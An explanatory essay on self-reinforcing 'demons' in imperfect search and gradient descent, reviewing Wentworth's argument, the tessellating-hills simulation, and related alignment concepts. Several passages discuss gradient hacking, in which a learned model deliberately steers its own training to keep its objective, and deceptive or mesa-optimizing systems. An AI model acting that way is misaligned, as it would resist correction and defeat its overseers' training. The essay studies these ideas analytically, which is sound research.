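# Toy demonstrations of self-reinforcing "demons" in imperfect search and gradient descent

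## Search, gradient descent and the meaning of "demon"

In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, a *demon* is a structure that arises inside a search and steers the search toward preserving it. The search can be biological evolution, a company's pursuit of profit, or the procedure that trains a neural network. The structure can be as simple as a ridge in a mathematical surface. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) gave the word this meaning, and in the same month another writer published a small simulation in which such a ridge seemed to form.

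The two main questions are whether demons can arise in simple searches without anyone designing them and, if they can, whether that tells us anything about large neural networks with billions of parameters. A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second, and most of the disagreement is about whether findings from simple searches apply to large networks.

### Search and loss

A search process looks for better candidates by repeated trial or small changes. It needs a pool of candidates and a way to score them. In natural selection, the candidates are variants of a genome, and the variants whose bearers leave more offspring spread. Training a neural network is also a search. The candidates are settings of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The score is the *loss*, a number that is lower when the network's outputs are better,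 and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

If a model has only two parameters, we can draw its loss as a surface above a flat map. The two directions on the map are the parameters, and the height above each point is the loss at that setting. This surface is the *loss landscape*. Nobody can draw the landscape of a real network, which has a direction for every parameter, but the arithmetic of moving around on it is the same.

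A good surface to practise on comes from a textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*. It is a long valley with the formula

loss = 0.1·x₁² + 2·x₂²

The bottom lies at (0, 0), where the loss is zero. The loss rises gently along x₁ and steeply along x₂. If the search starts at x₁ = −5, x₂ = −2, its initial loss is 0.1 × 25 + 2 × 4 = 10.5.

The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter alone increases. For this valley the slopes are 0.2·x₁ and 4·x₂, which at the starting point come to −1 and −8. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising x₂ lowers it eight times as fast. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter against its slope, by the slope times a small number called the *step size* (or learning rate). With a step size of 0.1:

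x₁ becomes −5 − 0.1 × (−1) = −4.9

x₂ becomes −2 − 0.1 × (−8) = −1.2

The loss at the new point is about 5.28, half of what it was. Gradient descent then repeats the process, computing the slopes at each new point and taking another step.

With a step size of 0.5, x₂ would jump back and forth between −2 and +2 forever. At 0.6, the first step lands on (−4.4, 2.8), where the loss is 17.6, well above its starting value. Small steps avoid these problems but are slow. At 0.1, the search needs 228 steps to bring both parameters within 1% of their original distance from the bottom, by Dive into Deep Learning's count, while the best fixed step size, about 0.476, needs 47.

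Practitioners often add *weight decay*, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* describes each update as multiplying every parameter by a factor slightly below 1 and then applying the usual gradient step. With a factor of 0.99, the point (−5, −2) shrinks to (−4.95, −1.98), and the gradient step then moves it to (−4.85, −1.18). Weight decay is usually meant to stop parameters from growing very large to fit noise in the data. It also matters for demons because, in the 2020 simulation, a ridge grows as one coordinate moves away from zero, and weight decay pulls that coordinate back.

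### What the slope leaves out

The hand calculation used only the slope at a single point. This causes no problem in the valley, because going downhill from any point leads to the bottom.

Dive into Deep Learning also gives a surface with one parameter, loss = x·cos(0.15πx). It has a shallow dip near x = −1.83, where the loss is about −1.2, and a far deeper one near x = 7.27, where the loss is about −7.0. Between them is a hump that peaks near x = 1.83, where the loss is about 1.2. At x = 0 the slope is +1, so gradient descent starting there with modest steps moves left into the shallow dip and stays. To reach the deeper dip, it would have had to climb the hump first.

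The shallow dip is a *local minimum*, a point from which every small change raises the loss, though lower points may exist elsewhere. A perfect search would have compared the two dips and chosen the deeper one. Gradient descent is an *imperfect search* because it uses only the local slope, so it can miss better options. Evolution is imperfect in much the same way because it tries small changes to existing genomes.

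Random noise reduces the problem. Networks usually train on a small random batch of examples at each step, so the estimated slopes vary from batch to batch. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* counts this as a benefit, because the variation can move the parameters out of a local minimum. The step size also affects where a run settles. From a start at x = 10 on the same surface, a run with step size 0.5 settles in the deep dip. With step size 2, the first step carries the run past the deep dip and the hump to about x = 0.58, and from there it moves left into the shallow dip. A run with this step size could not settle in the deep dip, which curves so sharply that each step near its bottom would overshoot by more than the last. The shallow dip is flatter, so the overshoots there slowly shrink.

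So where a search ends up depends on the starting point, the noise and the step size, as well as on which points are low. Demons are possible because the low points alone don't determine the outcome.

### What counts as a demon

A demon, in the broad sense, is a structure that exploits a search's imperfection to preserve or strengthen itself. It can do this because it affects where the search goes next, which in turn affects how strong the structure is. When these two effects reinforce each other, they form a *self-reinforcing loop*.

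When a ball rolling down a slope meets a low ridge at a slant, the ridge deflects it sideways. If the ridge is taller in that direction, the ball then runs along a taller part of it, which deflects the ball further. The landscape is fixed, and the "growth" is only a change in what the ball meets as it travels.

People confuse demons with several related ideas. The closest is the plain local minimum, a pit that also traps a ball. One reader of Wentworth's post asked how his twisting hills differed from a simple crater, and he replied that the shapes themselves were not importantly different. He was interested in the process that brings the ball there. If two bumps push in different directions, the ball can end up following at most one of them, and the bump that steers more effectively wins. Repeated many times, this produces *secondary selection*, a competition among structures inside the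 search that is won by those that best control its path, not by those that serve its objective. This competition does not occur when a search falls into the first pit it meets.

The reader then applied this to their own example, EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. One rule gained credit by inserting its own name as the creator of other, useful rules. The reader guessed that no rival would ever displace that rule, and so classed it as only a local minimum.

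Wentworth also required that bumps that steer well at one point in the landscape tend to keep steering well further along. He thought demons would not arise on a surface of pure noise, where the height at one spot is a poor guide to the height next to it. A single ridge that strengthens itself without beating any rival is hard to classify, because it fits the definition by keeping itself going but no selection has taken place. The 2020 simulation may be such a case.

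A *mesa-optimizer* is a different concept, introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without running a search. If gradient descent produces a network that also runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and its objective can differ from the one used in training. In a toy case from the paper, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to head for red things, and then go wrong in a maze with blue doors.

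That agent could cause trouble, but it has not influenced its own training. Gradient descent selected it because it scored well. The ridge, by contrast, runs no search and has no objective, but it persists by deflecting the ball.

*Gradient hacking* would combine the two. Evan Hubinger introduced the idea in *Gradient hacking*, which suggests that a mesa-optimizer that already performs well in training only as a means to another end might deliberately act so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. According to the Alignment Forum's *gradient hacking* entry, its likely motive is to preserve its objective. A later post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, requires that the model know something about its possible training paths that the training algorithm doesn't use, such as information about distant parts of its loss landscape, and that it use this knowledge to influence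 where training goes.

Gradient hacking and a ridge in a sum of sine waves both depend on gradient descent being local. Hubinger notes that, because of this, a gradient-hacking model would not have to move any minimum; a well-placed ridge would be enough. But a ridge in a sum of sine waves has no knowledge or purpose. If gradient hacking is possible, it is a very special kind of demon, and a simulation in which ridges form by themselves is at best weak evidence for it.

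### From daemons to demons

The word originally had a narrower meaning. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* finds a similar idea in a message Wei Dai posted to the SL4 discussion list on December 31, 2003, and dates the article that established the term to "probably" 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that article, also titled *Optimization daemons*, for Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. It claims that heavily optimizing a system can turn the system into an optimizer itself. In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection, which worked on DNA until some of it specified brains, and those brains went on to pursue goals that no longer reliably track reproduction.

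One way the article suggests to rule out daemons is to search only among candidates too simple to contain one. Its example is a three-layer non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons, which "will probably not erupt daemons no matter how hard you optimize them". By that standard, a surface with a handful of coordinates could not contain a daemon either, so toy landscapes could count as evidence only after the word took on a broader meaning.

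Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) used the narrow sense. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past, and then relies on it for the future. The search may turn up a *consequentialist*, which chooses actions by their expected results. It predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive, and it may stop predicting well under new conditions. Christiano asked whether the smallest logical circuit that solves a given problem could be such a daemon. He suspected not, since a circuit that has to reason that it should predict well ought to be larger than one that simply predicts. A later comment under the post accepted the counterargument that even the smallest circuit might do some learning internally, and that this learning might produce a deceptive optimizer.

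Christiano worried most about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computer program consistent with the data. He blamed the problem there on "too much compute", which is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's diagnosis that the search examines too little. Christiano suspected that daemons are also a problem for more realistic procedures, "though in a different shape".

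In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues tried to retire the word "demon". A footnote in their paper calls "optimization daemons" a potentially misleading framework with anthropomorphic overtones, and "mesa-optimizer" replaced the word in its narrow sense. LessWrong's *mesa optimization* page lists "optimization daemons" as a former name for the same line of work.

Wentworth reused the word in February 2020, dropping the *a*, and applied it to chemicals, genes and managers as well as hills. When a reader asked whether he meant to include things that are nowhere near intelligent, he said he was agnostic about how intelligent demons are and that his point was the process that produces them. Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not the same as an optimizer, and that an account of demons should focus on their deliberate choices to reinforce themselves, a stricter definition under which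 no toy landscape has contained a demon.

The broad reading is easier to test, because an experiment on a laptop can check whether a ridge captures a search without first settling whether the ridge has goals. But a positive result is less informative about the scheming systems that Yudkowsky and Christiano had in mind. Wentworth thought the loop needed a fairly rich search space with some structure, but he did not claim to know which properties of that space would start it.

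## The argument that imperfect search breeds self-preserving structures

*Demons in Imperfect Search* makes its case with a parable. A ball, which stands for gradient descent, rolls down a hill in a space of many dimensions. A steep drop lies just to one side of its path, with only a small bump in between. The ball jitters at random as it rolls, so it should eventually hop over the bump and fall a long way.

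In the story, the ball never crosses the bump. The bump grows taller the farther the ball rolls beside it, until no jitter could carry the ball across. The path then narrows, twists and flattens, and the ball rolls slowly down a very slight slope between high walls, never reaching the lower ground all around it.

The argument rests on Wentworth's explanation of the walls, which began as bumps that happened to run beside the ball's path for a while. Sometimes two bumps pushed the ball in different directions, and whichever prevailed went on steering it. After many such encounters, the ball tends to be rolling beside tall bumps that turn it away from competing ones. Wentworth says the walled path is nearly flat because a ball that has kept its height can still use a sharp drop to escape a competing bump's wall.

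One early reader found this arbitrary because the demons seemed able to shape the hill in any way, and nothing explained why they were weak at first and stronger further in. Wentworth revised the paragraph but replied that it was hard to be concrete without a good mathematical description of how demons arise. The parable describes an outcome without specifying what kind of hill would produce it.

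### The pattern, in chemistry and in companies

Wentworth identifies a pattern with four parts. First, an optimizing process searches for states that score well. Second, the process is imperfect. Gradient descent, for example, can fail to detect a drop behind a bump. Third, something exploits the imperfection, as the high walls do by hiding the drop. Fourth, if the search space is rich enough, a feedback loop can make the exploitation more and more complete, until a new optimizing process with quite different goals is running inside the old one.

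Wentworth's first real-world example is metabolism. Chemical systems tend toward states of lower free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work), and he treats this as a search by small random changes, where changes that lower free energy tend to persist. The search is imperfect because molecules often need a burst of energy to cross a barrier between one low state and a lower one. The rate of crossing falls exponentially with the barrier's height, so a catalyst that lowers the barrier by ten times the typical thermal energy speeds up the reaction by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

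Living things exploit this by raising some barriers and lowering others, which steers the chemistry toward particular states. On this account, the loop began when some early chemicals happened to shift barriers in a way that produced more copies of themselves. The copies shifted the barriers further, and so on. Wentworth counts evolution as the new optimizing process, and cells and enzymes as the demons it produced. He also describes the two processes as opposed, because chemistry runs free energy down while evolution often favours organisms that store it for later use.

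Wentworth's other detailed example is a company, which searches for profit by having people suggest things, try them and see what makes or saves money. But managers choose what to try, partly based on what sounds appealing to them and what will make them look good. Some actions that make a manager look good also change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it easier to look good without increasing profit. Each such change makes the next one easier, until profit has little to do with what the company does. Wentworth's remaining example, genes that bias inheritance in their own favour, has its own large literature in biology.

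Readers suggested elections and addiction as further examples, and Wentworth welcomed both. In elections, the search is voting. Winning politicians benefit from preserving the system that elected them, and some of what they can do in office widens the gap between winning votes and representing voters.

These examples aren't equally strong evidence. Chemistry plainly did give rise to things that steer chemistry, even if Wentworth's account of the first steps is only a sketch. The company example includes no actual company, and it starts with managers who already have interests and can plan. It illustrates intelligent agents capturing a search, which is much less surprising than a search producing something that captures it. The reader who raised EURISKO similarly observed that the parable seemed to be about demons that get smarter by competing, but only the managers looked smart among the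 three original examples.

### What has to be true for the loop to start

The parable moves quickly from "some bumps deflect the ball" to "demons control the ball". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises in addition to an imperfect search:

1. Variation: the structures in the search space differ in how they deflect the search.
2. Persistence: a structure that deflects the search at one point is still there, deflecting it in much the same way, further along the path.
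3. Reinforcement: the deflection takes the search to places where the structure is stronger.
4. Competition: structures pull in different directions, and the search can follow only one of them for long.

Variation, persistence and reinforcement together are enough for a self-reinforcing loop. Adding competition gives secondary selection, because a structure with even a slightly faster loop outgrows the others. Suppose two ridges start out equally strong, and one grows by 3% per search step and the other by 2%. After 500 steps, the first is about 130 times as strong as the second. If weight decay also shrank both by 2.5% per step, the first would still grow slowly, but the second would shrink toward zero.

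Any of the premises can fail. The smooth valley from Dive into Deep Learning has no ridges and therefore no variation, so gradient descent on it reaches the bottom. Persistence fails on Wentworth's surface of pure noise. It also fails for a search that keeps jumping to distant points, because no structure stays near it long enough.

I expect reinforcement to be the premise that fails most often in an arbitrary landscape, because deflecting a ball does not in itself make a ridge taller. An ordinary ridge has the same height all along and pushes the ball aside once. A ridge that slopes down in the direction it pushes weakens itself. For the loop to start, the ridge has to push the ball in the direction in which the ridge gets taller.

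In chemistry there is a reason for them to match. A molecule that speeds up the production of its own kind becomes more common, and the extra copies speed up production further. The company example is similar, because a manager who rewrites the rules of evaluation can use the new rules to gain more influence. Wentworth offers no comparable reason for the hill. A match could happen by coincidence in a space with a great many structures, which may be why he asks for a "rich enough" space, but we can't tell from richness alone how often that would happen.

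A search can be captured without competition. DaemonicSigil's *Tessellating Hills* (2020) is a simulation that followed Wentworth's post within the month. One reader suspected that its search had just got stuck on the first suitable ridge. DaemonicSigil conceded, on a different point, that the model was contrived.

### Selection or just a big pit

In Wentworth's account, competition also distinguishes a demon from a local minimum. The EURISKO reader questioned this distinction, asking why any local minimum couldn't be described as the work of a secondary optimizer whose objective is that minimum. Wentworth answered that it could be only if such a process were actually taking place, and the reader accepted this.

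A comment on the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research that covered the post in March 2020, proposed a less dramatic reading. Machine learning already has a notion of which local minima a search "selects", namely those with a large surrounding region from which every starting point leads down to them. On the one-parameter surface x·cos(0.15πx), for example, a search with small steps reaches the shallow dip from every start between −7.27 and 1.83, and the deep one from every start between 1.83 and 13.66. A start chosen at random from the whole range leads to the shallow dip about 43% of the time. These odds depend only on the widths of the two regions, not on any competition between structures during the search.

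For gradient descent without noise, this reading is always correct, since the starting point fixes the whole path. A demon is then just a place that descent reaches from a very large region of starting points. Selection might explain why that region is so large. If the features that steer the ball at one fork keep steering it at later forks, paths from many starting points converge on the same track. This explanation depends on persistence, which could be tested by recording which ridges steer the ball at early forks and checking whether they do so at later forks more often than chance would predict.

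Wentworth had no such measure, and his post ends by asking whether anyone can quantify the instability and identify the relevant parameters. An obvious candidate is the distance over which the landscape stays correlated, compared with the distance the search travels. But a long correlation distance is not enough by itself, because the smooth valley has one too.

### Restarts, annealing and loops without goals

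A computer search can escape traps that a chemical system can't. One commenter distinguished an algorithm working offline, for instance to find the best way to compress a dataset, from a physical agent acting in the world. Misleading features in the data can waste the algorithm's time, but it can return to a saved checkpoint, restart from a random point or run many copies in parallel, so nothing can trap it forever. Nothing can take its resources either. A physical agent can lose resources to an attacker, which grows stronger by using them, and the two may end up in an arms race. Another commenter noted that the walls in the toy picture don't draw energy from the ball to maintain themselves, as a living cell does from its surroundings.

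Wentworth's thread contains no reply to the restart objection. I think the objection shows that the word "indefinitely" in the parable is wrong, but how much more it shows depends on how common capture is. If half of all starting points lead to the same demon, the chance that ten independent runs all end there is about one in a thousand. If 99% of them do, the chance is about 90%. Restarting from a checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint predates the capture and the new run takes a different path, which requires some noise or a changed setting. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and from the loss alone, a ball creeping down a walled track looks like one that has nearly finished.

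Another reader pointed out that searches often get stuck in local minima and long shallow valleys, and that *simulated annealing* exists to deal with this. Simulated annealing proposes random moves, accepting all that lower the loss and accepting those that raise it with probability e^(−rise/temperature). It gradually lowers the temperature as it runs. Wentworth replied that he expected the problem in any imperfect optimizer, including annealing, though it would look different depending on what information the optimizer has access to. He added that the metabolism example is basically the physical system that simulated annealing imitates.

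The formula supports him on the point about walls. At a temperature of 1, annealing accepts a rise of 2 about 14% of the time, but a rise of 10 only about once in 22,000 tries. The same exponential applies to chemical barriers. Annealing handles bumps of a fixed, modest height well, but if the bumps grow while the temperature falls, it has the same problem as the ball. Using annealing doesn't determine whether the bumps grow, which is again the question of reinforcement.

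Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) raises a version of the worry about neural networks. Deep learning is famous for evading local minima when a network has many parameters, and Pope says nobody knows exactly how much of a problem demons are there. The tendency to evade local minima is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't fully answer the parable, because the ball in the parable never reaches a local minimum and is always on a very gentle slope. Pope also makes a much more speculative argument that if deep learning does develop such patterns, the brain probably does too, and they might even be part of how people come to have values, in which case preventing them could be disastrous.

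Pope remarks in a footnote that all this would sound less strange if Wentworth had called demons "attractors". The remark fits the complaint that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimizer. A microphone near its own loudspeaker produces a howl that feeds itself, but no one would say the howl has a goal. Wentworth emphasized the process that selects demons, which he called a secondary optimizer, though he also described cells and enzymes as inner optimizers of that process. Pointing to the selection process helps only where there is competition. Even then, the selection among ridges doesn't meet the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because nothing in the landscape represents an objective and searches for ways to satisfy it. I would use "loop" where only reinforcement is visible, and speak of a second optimizer only where rivals have demonstrably lost.

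### Demons without mesa-optimizers, and the reverse

Asya Bergal identified one advantage of the concept's looseness in her summary for the Alignment Newsletter. The concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is that training in diverse environments will favour a network that runs its own search, because searching may be the best way to do well across all of them. A narrow task gives much less reason to expect this. Wentworth's concern is about self-reinforcing flaws in the training procedure, and it doesn't depend on the task rewarding search. Bergal therefore thought that demons could be worth worrying about even where the conditions for mesa-optimizers fail.

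The harm she described is also different. A demon pushes the search strongly in a direction "orthogonal to its objective", which could be bad unless the objective captures everything people want. Two networks can have the same training loss but behave differently in ways the loss doesn't measure, and the demon's push can determine which one training produces. The result isn't necessarily worse, though, since a push unrelated to what people want doesn't have to work against it.

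Wentworth later went further in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (October 2020), arguing that the only distinctive problem mesa-optimizers pose is that they exploit an imperfect search. He supposes that the training objective is so good that any system scoring well on it in training will also do what we want in use. If training still produces a system that behaves badly, that system cannot have scored as well as possible, so the search must have missed a better one. If it did score as well as possible, the objective was at fault after all.

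Wentworth illustrated this with human evolution. Wanting contraceptive pills didn't reduce our ancestors' number of offspring, because the pills didn't exist, so even a perfect search in that environment would not have selected against the desire. Masturbation was always possible and presumably somewhat wasteful. Wentworth argued that a search that had fully optimized reproduction would probably have removed it, so he counted its persistence as a failure of the search.

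Commenters, including Evan Hubinger, objected to how Wentworth classified failures. One complained that his definition counts every failure that appears only in use as a fault in the objective, and that this covers almost all the feared AI scenarios, since they involve a system gaining capabilities it never had in training. Wentworth then made generalization from training to use a separate assumption. In his revised version, a system is aligned if its objective is good, it generalizes from training to use, and the objective is fully optimized. Good objectives and generalization need work whether or not mesa-optimizers exist, so the only problem specific to mesa-optimizers is that they exploit the search.

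The argument seems logically valid given the definitions, but it establishes only where a problem would have to come from. A search can stop short of the best answer for ordinary reasons, such as running out of time, without any structure having exploited it. The argument is a reason to consider demons more important if they exist, but it isn't evidence about how often they do.

### What falling loss rules out

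For gradient descent, there is a firm limit on what a demon can do, and it takes only a line of calculus. Imagine steps so small that the parameters move continuously, each at a speed equal to minus its own slope. Write L for the loss and gᵢ for the slope along parameter i. The loss changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parameters, of slope times speed:

rate of change of L = Σ gᵢ × (−gᵢ) = −Σ gᵢ²

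The sum of the squared slopes is the squared length of the gradient. A square is never negative, so the loss never rises. At the starting point in the earlier valley example, the slopes are −1 and −8, so the loss there falls at a rate of 1 + 64 = 65 per unit of time.

On any smooth landscape, however many ridges it has, no demon can make the training loss rise under idealized gradient descent. It can only slow the search or divert it. The slowing can be drastic because the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the slope. On a track with a slope of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0001 per unit of time, so reducing it by 1 takes 10,000 units of time and a track 100 units long. Halving the slope doubles the length of track needed and quadruples the time. Since the loss usually has a floor (often zero), the search cannot stay forever on ground whose slope remains above some fixed positive value.

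The limit applies only to the quantity that training minimizes. With weight decay, that quantity is the loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so the loss alone can rise while the penalty falls. Performance on new data can also get worse while the training loss falls.

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) uses a related property to argue against the analogy with life. The second law of thermodynamics requires a system as a whole to increase its entropy, but it doesn't require every part to do so as fast as possible. Living things can therefore maintain order in one place by burning something in another. Idealized gradient descent moves every parameter down its own slope, in the direction of steepest descent, so it doesn't allow this kind of trade-off between parameters.

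This weakens the metabolism example as evidence about training, since cells depend on a freedom that steepest descent lacks. But Conjecture was writing about networks that manipulate their own training, and its argument is weaker when applied to a plain ridge. Under steepest descent, a structure that hinders the search now can't make up for it with a later benefit. A ridge doesn't depend on this trade-off, because it changes which direction is steepest, so a ball that follows it is doing what gradient descent prescribes.

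Real training takes finite steps, and the guarantee loosens. In the valley, the exact change in loss on the first step, with step size η, is

change in L = −65η + 128.1η²

The second term comes from the curvature, which changes the slope during the step. At η = 0.1 the loss falls by 5.2, rather than the 6.5 expected from the slope alone. Beyond about η = 0.507 the second term is larger than the first and the loss rises, as it did with the step of 0.6. More generally, if a landscape's curvature never exceeds K in any direction, steps smaller than 2/K cannot raise the loss.

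Noise weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the ball is almost at the bottom of the valley, at x₁ = −0.05 and x₂ = 0, where the slope is only 0.01, and each slope estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, following the true slope lowers the loss by about 0.00001, while the noise raises it by 0.021 on average. So the guarantee is weakest on nearly flat ground between steep walls, which is where the demon appears in the parable. In this valley the rise doesn't accumulate, because the slope back down gets steeper as the ball moves up the wall.

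Both effects can also free the search. Noise was supposed to carry the ball over the original bump. With a step size of 0.1, a wall with curvature above 20 makes the ball overshoot by more with each step, and the ball may eventually leave the track. A growing wall can therefore hold a search that takes finite steps only if it gets taller without becoming too sharp.

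## The tessellating-hills experiment and its larger re-run

Wentworth described a hill but gave no formula. DaemonicSigil's February 2020 simulation supplied one that fits on one line. The hills in its landscape tessellate, meaning they fit together in a repeating pattern, like tiles.

### The landscape

A position in the landscape has 17 coordinates. One of them, x₀, is the main direction, and the other 16 are side coordinates. The loss is

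L(x) = −x₀ + ε·[x₁·splotch₁(x) + x₂·splotch₂(x) + … + x₁₆·splotch₁₆(x)]

The first term, −x₀, is a steady slope that lowers the loss by 1 for each unit of travel along x₀. The slope has no bottom, so without hills, a search would continue along it forever. Asya Bergal's summary in the Alignment Newsletter treats this term as the original objective.

The rest of the formula adds the hills. Each *splotch* is a pattern of hills and hollows that fills the whole space, and it is the sum of five random waves of the form

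s·sin(θ) + c·cos(θ), where θ = k₀·x₀ + k₁·x₁ + … + k₁₆·x₁₆

The numbers k₀ to k₁₆ are the wave's frequencies, which determine how quickly it rises and falls along each coordinate. Each is a whole number from −2 to 2, with all five values equally likely. Because they are whole numbers, every pattern repeats whenever a coordinate changes by 2π. The strengths s and c come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

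Most of the waves run at a slant. For example, a wave with frequency 1 along x₀ and x₇ and 0 along every other axis has crests at 45 degrees to x₀ and x₇, so a ball travelling along x₀ meets them at an angle and gets a push along x₇. The Alignment Newsletter describes the hills as valleys along each side axis that steepen with distance, which leaves out this slant.

The formula multiplies each splotch by its own side coordinate and by ε, which is 0.0025. A splotch is typically about 2.2 (the square root of 5) high, because each of its five waves has an average variance of 1. The hills of the seventh splotch are thus about 0.006 high where x₇ = 1 and about 0.35 high ten repeats out, where x₇ is about 63. They vanish at x₇ = 0, and hollows replace them where x₇ is negative.

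Because ε is so small, the landscape repeats almost perfectly over short distances. Over long distances the mixture of patterns changes, so the hills around a ball that has travelled far along x₇ mostly belong to the seventh pattern.

### One step of the search

The ball starts with all 17 coordinates at zero. The code then repeats four operations 5,000 times:

1. Compute the slope of the loss along each coordinate.
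2. Divide all 17 slopes by the length of the gradient, so that the rescaled gradient has length 1.
3. Add random noise to each rescaled slope, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√17, or about 0.24.
4. Multiply the results by 0.2 and subtract them from the coordinates.

Noise of that size in 17 directions typically has a total length of 1, the same as the rescaled gradient. On the first step, the slope is −1 along x₀ and about 0.006 in size along each side coordinate. The gradient moves x₀ forward by 0.2 and each side coordinate by about 0.001, while the noise moves every coordinate by about 0.05. So at first the side coordinates move almost entirely at random.

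The gradient keeps pointing the same way, though, while the noise mostly cancels out. In 2,500 steps the gradient can add at most 2,500 × 0.2 = 500 to x₀, which is about 80 repeats of the pattern. The noise's total effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it typically moves a side coordinate by about 2.4 (roughly 0.05 × √2,500), which is less than half a repeat.

DaemonicSigil wrote the code in PyTorch, a Python library for training neural networks, and set the random seed to 1729. The seed fixes both the landscape and the noise. Reproducing the run exactly also requires drawing the random numbers in the same order: first the side frequencies, the x₀ frequencies, the sine strengths and the cosine strengths, and then, at each step, the noise for x₀ followed by the noise for the side coordinates.

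DaemonicSigil called the method ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size and some noise, but it also rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Without this rescaling, ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steep ground and shorter steps on gentle ground. The two methods agree while the slope along x₀ dominates, because the gradient's length is then already about 1, but they differ once the hills are steep. The rescaled step never shrinks, so the ball cannot settle at the bottom of a hollow and keeps jumping around near it. The rescaling also limits runaway growth, because the gradient can never move a side coordinate by more than 0.2 per step.

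### The three phases

DaemonicSigil divided the run into three phases. For roughly the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rises steadily and the side coordinates wander more or less at random. Then a combination of splotches starts to reinforce itself sharply, using the steep slope along x₀. This growth slows after about step 3,500. From step 4,000 the ball is stuck in a local valley.

At 0.2 per step, the gradient can carry the ball at most 300 units sideways during the 1,500 steps of the second phase. Noise alone would take more than two million steps to carry it that far, because a random walk covers distance slowly. Large, sustained growth in the side coordinates is therefore good evidence that the gradient is causing it.

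DaemonicSigil expected the standstill to continue indefinitely, but the run includes only about 1,000 steps of it. The charts come from a single run, with no averaging over landscapes or noise. The seed, 1729, was probably not chosen after a long search for a good example, since mathematicians and programmers like the number for its own sake (it is the smallest that can be written as the sum of two positive cubes in two ways). But one run can only show that capture is possible in this kind of landscape. A single success would not be very surprising whether one landscape in twenty captured the ball or nineteen in twenty did.

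One reader couldn't see why the ball would stop, since the term −x₀ contributes the same slope everywhere. The reader suspected that the cause was rescaling each step to a fixed length. When the hills are steep, most of such a step goes sideways and little of it goes along x₀. With ordinary gradient descent, x₀ might have kept advancing at its usual pace.

Someone replied that the splotches also vary along x₀. The hills can therefore push directly against the ball's progress. This explains the standstill better than sharing a fixed step does, since sharing would slow the ball but part of each step would still go forward.

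The hills could have become steep enough to cancel the pull of −x₀, which has a slope of size 1. Each splotch has five waves with an average squared frequency of 2, so its slope along any one coordinate has a typical size of √10, or about 3.2. At a distance r from the x₀ axis, the typical slope of all the hills together along x₀ is ε·r·√10, which reaches 1 when r is about 126. The ball could travel up to 300 units sideways in the second phase, so it could have reached that distance.

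At that distance, the sideways slope of the hills would typically be about 4. If the hills never pushed back along x₀, the ball would still gain about 0.05 per step, or 50 units over the last 1,000 steps. That gain would be visible on a chart that climbs into the hundreds. The rescaling probably contributed to the slowdown, but measuring how much would require a run with ordinary steps.

The reader who suspected the rescaling also asked whether the experiment used any regularization, meaning an extra penalty such as weight decay. It didn't, so regularization can't explain why the chart of x₀ flattens. Weight decay could have produced a similar chart without any demons. If each step also shrank every coordinate by 1%, x₀ would level off at 20 even without hills, because the shrinkage of 0.2 there would cancel the gain of 0.2.

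### What the formula builds in

The argument in *Demons in Imperfect Search* depends on structures that differ, persist, reinforce themselves and compete. DaemonicSigil's formula provides all four fairly directly. The random waves make the splotches differ. Exact repetition makes them persist, since each ridge recurs every 6.28 units. Multiplying a splotch by its own coordinate lets it grow. The 16 splotches act on one ball, so they could compete, although readers disputed whether they did, and one reader got a similar capture with a single side coordinate.

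A splotch grows only if the ball moves away from zero along that splotch's own coordinate, and the random draw doesn't ensure that its ridges push the ball that way. In the run with seed 1729, some combination of splotches evidently pushed the ball that way. The experiment adds to the parable a case in which the ball found a self-reinforcing direction within a few thousand steps, even though DaemonicSigil didn't choose a ridge and aim it.

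Another reader asked why we should expect a natural search problem to have this property, and suggested two possibilities. The patterns might be intelligent enough to detect which direction would strengthen them, or a pattern might keep pushing in a direction that happens to strengthen it. The reader classed the simulation as the second kind, but somewhat rigged, because DaemonicSigil had built in the strengthening. DaemonicSigil accepted this summary and agreed that the model was contrived and shed little light on how common demons are in practice. DaemonicSigil had wanted to see demons form in a case simple enough to understand completely.

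Bergal drew much the same conclusion in the Alignment Newsletter. She thought the simulation illustrated the problem well, but that the space clearly needed "a fairly specific shape". She thought the natural next step was to work out what causes such shapes.

One of the less artificial parts of the shape is that a single parameter sets the strength of a pattern that depends on many others. In a simple two-layer neural network, each output weight multiplies the activity of a hidden unit, and that activity depends on the first-layer weights. Changing the output weight scales the hidden unit's contribution, much as moving along x₇ scales the seventh splotch's.

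In DaemonicSigil's toy landscape, no target limits the growth of x₇. A larger x₇ makes the hills higher but also makes the hollows deeper, and the ball can sit in a hollow, so x₇ can keep growing as long as the ball stays on the low side of the pattern. In a network, by contrast, an output weight that becomes too large makes the answers overshoot their targets, which raises the loss.

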